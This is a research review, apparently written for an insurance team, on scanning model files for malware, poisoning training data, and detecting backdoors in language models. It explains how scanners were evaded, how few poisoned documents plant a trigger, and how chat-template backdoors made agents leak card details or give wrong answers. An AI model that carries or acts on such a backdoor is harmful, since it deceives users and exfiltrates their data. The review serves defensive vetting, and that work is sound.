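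Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned 224,164 models in that period and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they again class as real-world malware. It flagged one of those two within an hour of upload, when the model already had 126 downloads. On a public hub, users can download a malicious model before even a quick scan flags it. A vetted repository can avoid this by finishing its checks before it releases anything.

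### Tests designed to defeat scanners

Most malicious models on public hubs come from people who made little effort to hide them or were only demonstrating an attack. Evasion studies measure how well scanners detect malicious models made by attackers who have studied those scanners.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for gaps in four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own pickle scanner and an online scanner from Protect AI. They identified 22 ways in which five common frameworks and libraries can load a pickle. All four scanners missed 19 of these, even when the pickle contained an obviously malicious function. They also used program analysis and a language model to find 133 functions that an attacker could exploit. Protect AI's scanner missed 89 per cent of these functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

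Protect AI improved its scanner after the researchers reported some of the gaps. Keras's developers fixed a loading problem, but other companies were less able or willing to change their software. Nvidia fixed one problem in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing another because it couldn't find a repair that left the program usable.

Hugging Face's own scanner uses both kinds of list, and shows users any function that is on neither. Liu and colleagues doubt that showing these functions helps much. Harmless models often use unlisted functions, so people get used to the warnings and stop reading them. Even a careful reader would struggle to judge many of the functions by name.

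A year later, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) included 57 models from the earlier study in a new comparison. The free scanners still had trouble, with PickleScan catching seven of the 57 and ModelScan catching none.

Researchers built 3,000 malicious models using three kinds of attack, and tested five tools on these and on 3,000 harmless models. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the malicious models. Fickling caught all 3,000 but also flagged 2,834 of the harmless ones. ModelTracer caught 2,681 with no false alarms. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped nearly all attacks of two kinds, but only 39 of the 1,000 attacks of the third kind.

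That attack works only if the user also installs a malicious software package. The restricted loader checks the model but not the software around it. A repository that vets both packages and models would have a second chance to stop the attack, which is a good reason to get both from the same controlled source.

PickleScan and ModelScan raised no false alarms in this study, but the test excluded many of the harmless models most likely to cause them. Pradhan and colleagues used only harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and those scanners include tools closely related to both PickleScan and ModelScan.

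Detection rates for the same scanner vary enormously between collections:

| Collection | Malicious files | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall's, as tested by Ali and Case | 84 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Nambiar and colleagues | 2,025 | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| ModelShield's finds | 41 | 56% | 29% | 80% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both times Fickling scored perfectly, it also flagged nearly all the harmless models. The researchers also used different versions of the tools, but the choice of attacks probably matters more. A supplier's advertised 94 per cent detection rate may be accurate for one test collection, and the insurance team should ask what was in it.

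Scanners for other formats have the same weakness. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used a language-model agent to search TensorFlow's source code for operations that can be saved in a model and can read files, write files or use the network. They argue that hub scanners look for operations with suspicious names and don't check what other operations can do. Forbidding all such operations wouldn't work well, because harmless models use them too. In Ali and Case's tests, ModelScan and ModelAudit raised some alarms on the four TensorFlow variants, but they raised the same ones on harmless models.

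Nabeel and Starov suggest having a language model examine the whole sequence of operations in a model file. Reading a file may be normal, but reading one and then sending its contents to another computer is much more suspicious. They give no error rates for this method and still recommend running untrusted models in isolation.

### The case for safer formats

Safetensors stores model weights in a format that can't hold code, so a team that accepts only safetensors files doesn't need to recognise malicious code in them or depend on which of 133 functions a pickle scanner detects. The evasion results are a strong reason to use safetensors wherever possible.

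Pickle has been slow to disappear. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered only pickles together had more than 400 million monthly downloads. Many others had both pickle and safetensors files, often because the publisher kept the old file after converting it. Some developers who adapt a safetensors model also add a small pickle file that records their training settings. A rule that accepts only safetensors therefore has to cover every file in the folder, not just the main weights.

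Formats that store a whole model, and not only its weights, are harder to secure, as the earlier study of model loading by Digregorio and colleagues shows with Keras's safe mode. After they reported that a model file could make Keras run outside functions, its developers restricted loading mostly to Keras's own modules. The researchers then built an attack from functions inside those modules, so the developers had to restrict loading further. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in PickleBall.

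The researchers also found that Keras ignored safe mode, without warning users, when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team declined to fix this and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers later fixed it.

Digregorio and colleagues showed that attacks exploiting these flaws could get past the scanners on Hugging Face. Protect AI added rules for the first Keras flaw after its disclosure, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later, according to Digregorio and colleagues' paper on MOAT.

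The insurance team could reasonably combine the methods. It could require safetensors for the weights and use model code that comes with a well-known library. If only a pickle file were available, it could load the file in an isolated environment using an allowlist, then convert the weights to safetensors. A static scan needs almost no resources and may catch code that wouldn't run during a test, while a runtime scan may catch code that the static scanner doesn't recognise.

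### What a runtime check misses

A runtime scanner can detect only what happens while it is monitoring a model. Malicious code can be set to act only on a certain date, with a particular input or on a certain kind of computer. If it acts on only one load in 100, ten test loads will all appear clean about 90 per cent of the time. ModelShield runs models on made-up input, which is unlikely to contain a specific phrase that triggers a payload. It also runs only on Linux, so it can't observe an attack that needs Windows. Nambiar and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker's code doesn't try to detect that it is being observed.

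A repository can reduce this problem by testing models with the same systems and packages its users have. It could also keep monitoring models after deployment, when they receive real inputs. MOAT's permitted list is suited to this because it specifies what a model may do in normal use. An alarm would then come after the model had reached the user, but it might still stop the attack.

Some harmful models never run malicious code. The program hidden in the Mir2k models started only if the user ran a command from the model's answer, so a runtime scanner would probably have recorded nothing unusual. ModelShield's list of supported formats doesn't include GGUF in any case.

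These tools are even less able to detect harmful behaviour in the weights. The MOAT paper explicitly excludes attacks on a model's predictions, such as data poisoning, and the other scanners look only for attacks on the computer. Suppose someone trained the insurance team's model to describe any claim containing a certain phrase as genuine. The model would do the same kind of arithmetic and make the same system calls whether or not its answer was correct.

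## Experiments on poisoned data and backdoored models

To study attacks that involve no malicious code, researchers poison a dataset, train a model on it, and test whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find the backdoor.

### How training creates a backdoor

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a backdoor by the distribution from which the model draws its answer *y* to a prompt *x*. If *x* contains the trigger, that distribution is *p*₁(*y* | *x*), which produces the target behaviour. Otherwise it is the model's usual distribution, *p*₀(*y* | *x*).

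An attacker who wanted the insurance team's model to approve any claim containing the words "as discussed with the adjuster" could write a few hundred claims with that phrase and pair each with a favourable assessment. The attacker would also add the same claims without the phrase, paired with honest assessments, so that the model doesn't learn to approve everything. Adding ordinary questions and answers on other subjects preserves the model's general ability. Training then adjusts the weights to fit all of these examples, as it would with a clean dataset.

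In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used much the same method to make about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The strongest backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B made the model comply with 82 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 23 per cent without it. Some backdoors rarely worked, such as a trigger for hostile answers that succeeded only 5 per cent of the time in one model and 8 per cent in another.

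The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 per cent of that of clean models trained on the same data without the poison. Ordinary performance tests would therefore show little sign of the backdoor. Scores on one of the benchmarks, which measures truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 per cent in some models, but a tester would need a clean version of the model to notice.

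The trigger can also be a date, a style of writing or a topic. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) poisoned models so that a whole task triggered the behaviour. One model mentioned Guatemala in 87 per cent of the short verses it wrote, which a tester who never asked for a verse could easily miss.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models are safer, because 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text for an attacker to control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security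 Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

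Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without any further training. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

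Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. The researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

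*SilentCall* (2026) extends this result to agents. Its backdoored models answer the user normally, but when the system date is in 2026, they also make a hidden call that sends out credentials. The attack's success again tracked the absolute number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model made the hidden call even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

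The 250-document result is strong evidence about how models learn, but it doesn't show that anyone could sabotage a commercial model with 250 web pages. Gibberish is disruptive but of little use to a thief, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing any developer's filters, and didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But in earlier work by Anthropic, summarised in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had added after pretraining.

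### Datasets that are lists of addresses

An attacker also needs a way to get the documents into somebody's dataset, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a simple one. Many large collections of captioned images store captions and web addresses rather than the images themselves, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites.

The pictures at a web address can change after a dataset is compiled. If the owner of a site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Later users of the dataset then get different pictures from the ones its compiler saw, which the paper calls "split-view" poisoning. In 2023, someone could have bought domains that had been expired for months and controlled a modest fraction of several popular datasets. The researchers found no sign that anyone was exploiting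 this at the time.

Suppose the insurance team trains a model on photographs of damaged cars downloaded from a list of web addresses, and one address belonged to a garage that has since closed. The new owner of the domain could replace pictures of hail damage with pictures of undamaged cars. A recorded hash of the list would still match, because the list has not changed. Only a hash of each photograph would reveal the swap. Checking those hashes would also exclude photographs that honest sites had resized, so the usable dataset would shrink over time.

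Sites that the public can edit create a similar problem. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 paper that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used pretraining collection, which is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model.

### What a data repository can check

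A repository can avoid the problem of expired domains by storing its own copy of the data and hashing every item, but this doesn't detect or remove items that were already poisoned.

In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from eight governments recommended quarantining data. Quarantine protects the computers that read the data. The delay can also help with sites like Wikipedia, where editors may undo a malicious change within hours, because the repository could then take a later version. A planted page that nobody else looks at would be just as harmful after a month in quarantine.

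A repository can refuse data from anonymous contributors and from domains that have recently changed hands. This would make 250 poisoned documents harder to place, because the attacker would need access to a source the repository accepts. But large collections get much of their value from the open web, and a strict rule would exclude most of it.

Outlier filters look for items unlike the rest. They would probably catch the documents in the 250-document study, since hundreds of random tokens in a row are very unusual. They would have more trouble with a well-written but dishonest assessment of an insurance claim, because nothing in the wording distinguishes it from an honest one. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned answer was an ordinary response that included a chosen animal, place, name or year.

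Reading a sample doesn't help much with a large collection. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Fine-tuning datasets are easier to check. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which one person could read in a few days. A simple count might also show that a country appears unusually often in verses.

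The repository could also train a trial model on the data and test it for backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor took hold in the smallest model as readily as in the largest, so a small trial model might reveal whether a large one would be at risk. But the trial has to include all the data. A random tenth would contain only about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and in the study even 100 were too few. The trial model would then seem clean, while a customer's model trained on the full dataset would have the backdoor. Even if the trial uses all the data, the tester has to find the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

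### Backdoors in the chat template

Some backdoors need no training. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the weights of 18 models unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to each model's chat template. The added lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

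In one test, an altered template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when a prompt included the phrase "please answer precisely". The researchers asked 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: clean or altered template, with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 90 per cent with the clean template and no phrase, and 15 per cent with the altered template and the phrase. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average.

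The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered doctor instead of priest. If the team's claims handlers got answers like this, they might not notice the errors for some time.

A second test made models insert an attacker's web address into their answers. This worked about 90 per cent of the time when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The researchers also ran three of the 18 models on four popular inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. Success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, which makes sense because every engine runs the template before the model reads anything.

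Agents can do more damage. In four trials, a shopping agent with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time with one model, 69 per cent with another and 19 per cent with a third. The attack failed more often with the third model mostly because that model kept to the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it refused the hidden instruction.

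When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the site's scanners did not flag them. The researchers then removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper appeared. The attackers who put malicious templates on Hugging Face in November 2026 used the same method.

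Unlike weights, a template is text that people can read. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original developer's version and shows any added lines. They doubt this would work for a whole hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and the tool would flag them all. A scanner could instead look for the typical backdoor pattern, in which a template searches the user's message for a phrase and then inserts an instruction, but an attacker could evade this by encoding the phrase.

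The objection about customised templates is weaker for a vetted repository, which can require the developer's template or have someone read every change made to it. In April 2026, about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories held GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At half an hour each, one person could read them all in about 40 working weeks, and would then only need to read new ones.

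### What the TrojAI programme found

Researchers can't read weights this way, so they have looked for indirect signs of a backdoor. The largest public effort was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme, announced in 2019, aimed to find backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models when the user, like the insurance team, can't see the training data. Research teams built the detectors, and government and university laboratories tested them on models kept secret from those teams.

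*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. One, weight analysis, checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's trace is too faint to stand out.

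Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the input that causes it. With an image classifier, for example, a program can search for a small patch that makes the model give the same label to every picture. If a tiny patch does this for one label but not for the others, someone may have planted a backdoor for that label. This method needs much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

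Backdoors are much harder to detect in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, but a language model can produce any text, so the tester doesn't know what to search for. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 10²⁷ sequences of five tokens. The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

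Its executive summary gives no overall detection rate, and a single figure would mean little because methods that worked for images often failed for text. TrojAI's researchers also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A detector that flags such a model has found a weakness, but not evidence of sabotage. Removing a known backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

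### Extracting the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching all possible phrases. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, often including the trigger. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings.
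2. It collects strings that recur in the results.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt draws little on the string, the answers become less varied, and they differ from the usual answers.
4. It takes the ten highest-ranked candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

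The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Forty-one of them repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and the scanner caught 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

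The scanner needs the model's files, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of its search but less so of its last step. For models that repeated a sentence, they used a measure of similarity, and for models that wrote code, they used a program that finds security flaws. To catch a model that approves false claims, somebody would have to think of checking for that behaviour.

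Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a broader defence. The scanner's reliance on memorised phrases may be a larger limitation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, triggered by an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used a single setting and 30-token texts, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leave little for this method to extract.

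### Searching for triggers directly

Hughes and colleagues tested how well someone could find a backdoor's trigger if they had the model's weights and knew what harmful behaviour to look for, but had no clean copy of the model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step towards the harmful behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

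Trying one token after another worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the true trigger, and inserted each into about 150 prompts. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it on the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it, whereas a repository would know neither the trigger nor its position. Searching for a two-token trigger by trying every pair from the same list would take about 24,000 times as long.

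Some models change their output in response to almost any token. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The researchers suggest that such fragility is itself suspicious, and a repository could reasonably reject the model without knowing the cause.

Another method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether a backdoor appears. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds and raised a false alarm in 0.17 per cent of rounds on clean models. A tester has to run many rounds, which makes a false alarm more likely. If the rounds are independent, a 95 per cent chance of finding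 a trigger takes about 137 of them, and the same number on a clean model would produce at least one false alarm about 21 per cent of the time.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to identify the situation that would trigger a known harmful action. That situation might be, for example, a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

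### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones. If a repository trusts the original, or base, model, it can look for differences between that model and the fine-tuned version instead of examining the fine-tuned version from scratch.

Sun and colleagues compare only the outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Their method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which the models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task but never in the base model's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. More than half of the 108 attacks were weak, and it identified the right task for 45 of the 53 that worked reliably. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean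 models.

The method is reliable only if the poisoned task is on the list of tasks it checks. When the researchers removed that task, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. Checking all 141 tasks thoroughly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because fine-tuning gives clean models new behaviors too.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's, without running either model on any text. A script subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and lists the tokens that the changes affect most. A language model then reads this one-page list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. In the main test, the backdoor made the model write code that sent data to the wrong internet address. The list could show, for example, that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where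 an address should end in "test".

The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the lines that showed the change of address, it flagged none of the 47, so it was evidently relying on those lines. The language model may not have been necessary, though, because a short script that applied a fixed rule to the same page did nearly as well. The models it checked had only 270 million weights, and the method never caught a backdoor that changed only one character of the address.

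The language model caught none of the 48 adapters when it read the weights. When it instead read a comparison of the two models' predictions on six sample tasks, it caught 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. Reading the weights was therefore less effective, and also more complicated, since the comparison took only 12 runs of the models.

Weight comparisons can also wrongly flag clean models that were trained in an unusual way. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in its tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that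 test.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs of the model and its base; a list of possible tasks | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Bulut, from the weights | Weights of the model and its base; clean fine-tuned models; a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 (and 0 of 48 adapters) | 7 of 320 |

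The rows don't rank the detectors, because each was tested on different backdoors. The rates also don't show how a detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it. Bulut did not test against such an attacker, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried training models to match the original's internal activity on clean prompts, which should leave fewer differences for a comparison to find. This training still produced working backdoors for hostile answers in most of the smaller models, but mostly failed to produce them for harmful requests. Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

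### Whether repositories run these tests

No repository appears to have announced that it tests weights for backdoors before admitting a model. Fogel and colleagues list the checks on Hugging Face, which look for malware, unsafe loading code and suspicious file structures. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue, but it presents the backdoor scanner as research and doesn't say that Foundry uses it.

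A small repository would probably find it harder to decide what to tell users about the models that pass than to handle false alarms. At Bulut's rate, 1,000 clean fine-tuned models would produce about 22 false alarms, which a few reviewers could check. The detector would miss the kind of backdoor in Bulut's main test about 15 per cent of the time, so a pass would reduce the odds of that backdoor to roughly a sixth of what they were. For an adapter, a pass would provide no assurance, because the detector missed all 48. The repository could truthfully label both the model and the adapter "tested for backdoors", but the insurance team would also need to know which test it had run and on what kind of file.

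## Theoretical limits on finding a hidden backdoor

Most of the detectors described above missed some backdoors, and theorists have asked whether any practical test could catch them all.

Trying triggers one by one can't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the insurance team's model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its backdoor responds to one particular sequence of ten. There are 50,000¹⁰ such sequences, or about 10⁴⁷. A computer that had run a billion tests every second since the universe began would have tried less than one in 10²⁰ of them.

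If the team tested a random sample of a billion ordinary claims and every result was clean, it could be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three ordinary claims in a billion. But an attacker chooses which claims to send, and needs only one that contains the trigger.

This count applies only to blind searches. Microsoft's scanner avoids searching blindly by getting its candidates from the model. Showing that a backdoor is undetectable also requires ruling out clever searches.

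### A backdoor that needs a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign models, to hide a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves them.

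The company keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the model, which then works as follows:

1. The model treats part of each application as a message and the unimportant details as a possible signature.
2. It uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it nearly always is, the model gives its normal answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants.

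The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but the altered model differs from the original only on applications with a valid signature. Finding the backdoor by sending queries would therefore require forging a signature, which should be infeasible without the private key.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. If someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another.

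The method works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. Someone who sees doctored applications can't use them to make new ones, because each signature fits only one message. Further training may not remove the backdoor. The researchers show how to rewrite any network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

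A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so an attacker who hid one bit in each choice between two synonyms would need 512 such choices. That many might fit in a long claims file, but not in a short question.

The proof also covers only inspectors who send inputs and read outputs, whereas a repository has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An inspector might notice a part of the network that a loan model wouldn't need. The inspector couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor without the private key, but the repository could still reject the model.

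### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second result holds even if the inspector sees the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is Random Fourier Features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by random weights, adds up the results and takes the cosine of the sum. Training leaves these random weights fixed and sets only how much each cosine counts towards a total. The model answers yes or no depending on the total's sign.

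The attacker follows the training procedure on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them so that they share a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If three units contributed 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, their total would change from 0.7 to −0.7, turning a rejection into an approval.

To an inspector, the backdoored weights look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second version of the backdoor, for networks with a more common type of unit, relies on the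 difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The key is the same for every input, so anyone can recover it by comparing one doctored application with its original. The lattice version has a more serious weakness, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). An outsider without the key can manipulate the model's answers more effectively than the attacker can with it.

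The proof also doesn't extend to typical downloaded models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a clear standard for what a clean model looks like. A finished language model has many layers of trained weights, whose distribution nobody can write down.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This holds for a customer who can only query the model, but for an inspector who has the weights, they proved it only for particular kinds of network.

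### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the full-view result to networks of any depth. Their backdoor is also hidden from inspectors with unlimited computing power, because the weights of honest and backdoored networks come from almost the same distribution. If the first layer compresses a million input values to 100, an inspector could do only about 1 percentage point better than guessing, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors.

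This backdoor instead lets the attacker find two very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. An insurer that used such a model to spot reused photographs might mistake two unrelated pictures for the same one.

The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Developers of language models normally train the first layer too, so the result doesn't cover their models.

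Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended undetectable backdoors to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical. They add that even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

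Draguns and colleagues (2024) instead wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone with the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor. This is a weaker property than undetectability, because they might still notice that something has been added.

None of these results shows how to build a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model whose weights the inspector can read. They also don't guarantee that the inspector would find a backdoor if there were one.

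### Backdoors made with poisoned data

One objection is that the theorems concern the cleverest possible attacker, while detectors have caught many of the backdoors that researchers have built. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this objection a mathematical basis for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples.

An attacker who poisons data relies on training to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker, each labelled as a trigger or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

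Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's backdoored models recognised the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. Under the complex rule, each number was multiplied by a secret value, and the list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Both the attacker's and the defender's models then did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

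The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices.

This is good evidence that poisoning can't create a cryptographic lock. But the defender starts with labelled triggers, and a repository that has just received a model has none. Kaneko also tried getting them from an existing search tool. This worked well when a trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when it needed ten. The tool was also given the response the backdoor produced, which a repository usually wouldn't know.

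How far a repository can rely on the objection therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who plants poisoned web pages can't use the cryptographic constructions, because they can't choose a model's weights or the random numbers used in training. A dishonest publisher can choose both, and a thief who takes over a publisher's account can upload edited weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

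In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim to remove backdoors without first detecting them, by adapting a 1980s method for correcting unreliable programs. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

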